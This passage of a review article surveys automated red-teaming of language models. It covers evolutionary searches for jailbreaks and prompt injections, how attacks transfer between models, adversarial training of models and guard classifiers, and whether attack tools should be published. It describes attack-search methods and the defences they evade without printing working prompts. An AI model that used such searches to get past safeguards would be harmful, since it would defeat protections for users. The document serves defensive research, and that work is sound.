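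Such measures can show differences that a success rate does not. In one *ASPIRE* comparison that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a search that only refined known attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored had a success rate of 40% but found 81. The defence PIGuard lowered the success rate more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but it removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities. None of the three defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

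Counting groups of similar prompts instead of cells doesn't solve the problem. Shelar and Desell (2026) followed up ToxSearch with *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, in which they divided the population into "species" of similar prompts. They compared two ways of forming species and two definitions of similarity: closeness in an embedding, and whether each prompt logically implies the other. They ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 tests per run.

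The best prompts became less varied over time in every combination, and keeping more species did not reliably make them more varied. With one way of forming species, measuring similarity by embeddings kept the strong prompts spread over many topics, while measuring it by logical implication concentrated them in variants of a few. Both reached about the same toxicity scores, so the scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

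Coverage also depends on how long the search runs. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests agents, kept covering new combinations of risk and strategy as it generated more attacks. An empty cell may therefore mean only that the search stopped too early. In AutoPI's sweep, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques never succeeded, but the sweep stopped at the first success in each scenario, so it may not have tried those 54.

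Coverage is even harder to measure on robust targets, where few attacks succeed. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke six of 97 scenarios, two competitors broke five each, and the benchmark's fixed attack alone broke four. AutoPI's successes covered nine techniques and the best competitor's covered seven, but one more success could have changed that ranking.

A filled cell with a confirmed success is good evidence of a weakness, but the share of filled cells is much weaker evidence of how many weaknesses the model has. The share is most useful for comparing two searches that use the same grid, labels and budget.

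### Do the failures carry over to other models?

If an attack works on many models, mapping one model's weaknesses also partly maps those of the others. Samvelyan and colleagues tested each finished archive on other models, with four attempts per prompt. On average, the prompts succeeded about half as often as they did on the model they had evolved against.

Prompts evolved against Llama 2 succeeded in 64% of cases on Mistral 7B, which was easier to attack, but prompts evolved against Mistral succeeded in only 1% of cases on Llama 2. A search against a model that is easy to attack can stop at simple attacks that fail on a more robust one.

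Shelar and Desell found a similar drop with ToxSearch. They took 437 prompts evolved against Llama 3.1 8B and ran each once on six other models. Average toxicity scores were 30% to 54% lower than on Llama 3.1. Part of this drop may be due to chance, because a prompt could enter the set through one unusually toxic answer from Llama 3.1.

In the ToxSearch paper, the transferred prompts drew the most toxic answers from Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, with average toxicity scores of 0.24 and 0.21. The two Llama 3.2 models averaged 0.16 and 0.19, and they refused far more often than the others. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that prompts transferred best within the Llama family. Safety training seems to have mattered more than a shared design.

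### Training on what the search finds

A developer can pair each successful attack with a safe response, train the model on these pairs, and run the search again to see what attacks still work.

*Rainbow Teaming* includes an early version of this loop. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 15 archives against Llama 2 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. On the 300 prompts in the other three archives, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on two tests of general ability each fell by less than one percentage point. When the team ran a new search against the trained model, 39% of the prompts in the final archive worked.

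Google DeepMind used the same approach on a much larger scale for Gemini 2.5, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe. They prepared the training data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as e-mail and has access to private information.
2. They used automated attacks to find injections that made the model leak this information, then generated many thousands of variants.
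3. They produced safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only those in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

The training taught the model to carry on with the user's task, whereas the Llama 2 model had learned to refuse.

When the team tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then developed new injections against Gemini 2.5. Each injection had to work in many conversations with different private details, and the table shows the success rate of the best one. The training data included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool.

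| Attack method | E-mail: Gemini 2.0 | E-mail: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, which also writes ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, which produces random-looking tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points. The training nearly eliminated attacks made of random-looking tokens but worked less well against those written in ordinary language. TAP needed no more queries than before to find its best injections.

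The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. The team thinks its better ability to follow instructions made it easier to attack in ordinary language. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, so the training did no obvious damage to its usefulness, but the leaderboard doesn't show how the same model would have done without the training.

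Adding a warning after the untrusted text reduced TAP's success in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had limited TAP's success to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning. However, the warning may also stop the assistant from sharing private information when a user wants it sent to someone they trust.

### Attackers and defenders that evolve together

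Shi, Lin and colleagues describe one round of the loop. Some 2026 systems repeat it automatically, so the attacker always faces the latest defence.

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that take both images and text. Its method, CEMMA, leaves the images unchanged and evolves only the text. A language model rewrites prompts, combines the structure of one with the goal of another, or applies the difference between a successful and a failed prompt to a third. Successful attacks go into a growing archive. After each generation, CEMMA trains the target on this archive and a much larger number of harmless conversations.

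The table compares CEMMA with ordinary training on a fixed set of attacks, using Qwen3-VL-8B and attacks from outside the training data. AdaShield is a defence that adds protective instructions to the prompt.

| Version | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Fixed training set | 7.7% | 0% |
| CEMMA | 2.5% | 0% |
| Original model with AdaShield | 2.5% | 20% |
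| Fixed training set with AdaShield | 1.3% | 40% |
| CEMMA with AdaShield | 1.3% | 7.5% |

CEMMA resisted attacks as well as AdaShield did, without the extra refusals. But most of these percentages are consistent with a test of only about 80 attacks, which would make the gap between CEMMA and the fixed training set about four cases. The experiment also ran for just three generations of 20 candidates.

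*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate guard model instead of the chatbot. The guard classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe, so developers can put the same guard in front of different chatbots.

DARWIN's attacker keeps a pool of strategies for disguising requests. It collects some from public sources and creates others by mutation and crossover. A new strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from the existing ones and works on a test model. When an attack fails, the attacker adds a second strategy to the first. It chooses the second strategy using a table of which combinations have worked, and updates the table after every attempt.

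The guard then trains on the disguised prompts. The attacker also disguises harmless requests in the same way, and the guard has to learn to let these through. Without these harmless examples, the guard could learn to block any prompt in a strange format.

Qi and colleagues measured how many harmful prompts each guard caught, averaged over nine benchmarks. They built their guard on Qwen3Guard, which caught 84.7%.

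| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Evolving attacker that ignores the current guard's responses | 91.7% |
| Full DARWIN | 95.0% |

About half the gain over Qwen3Guard came from training on a fixed set of attacks. Generating new attacks during training and letting the strategies evolve each added two to three points.

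The guard remained usable, letting through nearly all requests on six standard benchmarks of harmless prompts. On a harder set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it let through 80%, compared with 59% for YuFeng-XGuard, the rival that caught the most harmful prompts. DARWIN's figure fell to 59% when the team removed the disguised harmless requests from the training data, and to 25% when it removed all harmless requests. Both changes raised the share of harmful prompts caught, so a higher catch rate may only mean that a guard blocks more requests of every kind.

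### Does training help only against known attacks?

The main objection to this loop is that a model learns to recognise the attacks in its training data and stays open to everything else. The results for Llama 2 and Gemini support part of it:

| Model | Success of old attacks, before and after training | Success of a new search, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92% → 0.3% | 92% → 39% |
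| Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | 92% → 18% | 89% → 42% |

(The last figures for Gemini are averages of the six tests above.) In both cases, old attacks made the improvement look much larger than it was. Shi, Lin and colleagues say that without the new attacks they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. But the new searches succeeded less than half as often as before, so the models had learned to resist more than the known attack texts.

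Training on too narrow a set of attacks can even make a model more vulnerable. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers added attacks generated by reinforcement learning to a model's training data. The attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Similarly, Anthropic reported that training a model to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted.

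Defenders of the method reply that these are arguments for more varied attacks. *DARWIN* gives the most direct evidence for this. Qi and colleagues excluded whole families of attacks from the guard's training, then tested the guard on them. As the pool of training strategies grew from 50 to 200, the success rate of the excluded attacks fell from 54% to 26%. It fell only to 49% when the pool stayed at 50, and to 38% when the attacker evolved without feedback from the current guard. Training on more varied attacks helped the guard resist unfamiliar ones, as did training on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses.

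Even a varied set of attacks can't show that a model is robust, because nobody can list all possible attacks. DARWIN's attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against models from LSA and MAGIC, two earlier systems in which attacker and defender had improved together. A defender that resists the attacker it trained with may still be vulnerable to a different one. Nasr and colleagues' results for MetaSecAlign also suggest this.

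The training is therefore worthwhile as one layer of protection, especially when it barely reduces the model's usefulness. Developers should judge it by running a new search against the trained model, preferably with an attacker that wasn't used in the training.

### Should researchers publish these tools?

Researchers currently follow quite different policies:

| System | What the researchers released |
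|---|---|
| AutoPI | the code and the attacks it generated |
| DARWIN | the code for attacker and guard, and the trained guard |
| *NAAMSE* | the code |
| CEMMA | the code; the paper prints its instructions to the mutator in redacted form |
| ToxSearch | the code; researchers can request the prompts |

Damianakis and Psounis know of no public code for *ASPIRE*, for OpenAI's GPT-Red or for the search by Nasr and colleagues.

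The main argument for publishing is that it improves testing. Without the original code, other researchers have to rebuild an attack from its description, as *Learning to Inject* did with the search by Nasr and colleagues, and a weak copy makes defences look stronger than they are. Public code also lets small teams test their own products, and shared attacks give them training data they could not afford to produce.

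The argument against these tools is that attackers can use them too. *Claudini* offers the reassurance that its algorithms require a model's weights, but most of these systems need only black-box access. Costs are also low. Shi, Lin and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*DARWIN* provides some evidence that published attacks help attackers. When Qi and colleagues stopped their attacker from collecting strategies from outside sources, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78% to 52%. The same public strategies also helped to train the guard, which is some evidence that published attacks help defenders too.

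Publishing a set of attacks and publishing the search that produced them carry different risks. Developers can train against a fixed set, which soon becomes much less effective, as the old attacks on Gemini did. A search tool stays useful longer because it can produce new attacks on the trained model, which also makes it a better test. Redacting the mutator's instructions gives limited protection, since a capable language model could probably help rewrite them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the search code and scoring method, and to give vetted researchers access to attacks that still work on deployed models, once the developers have had time to respond.
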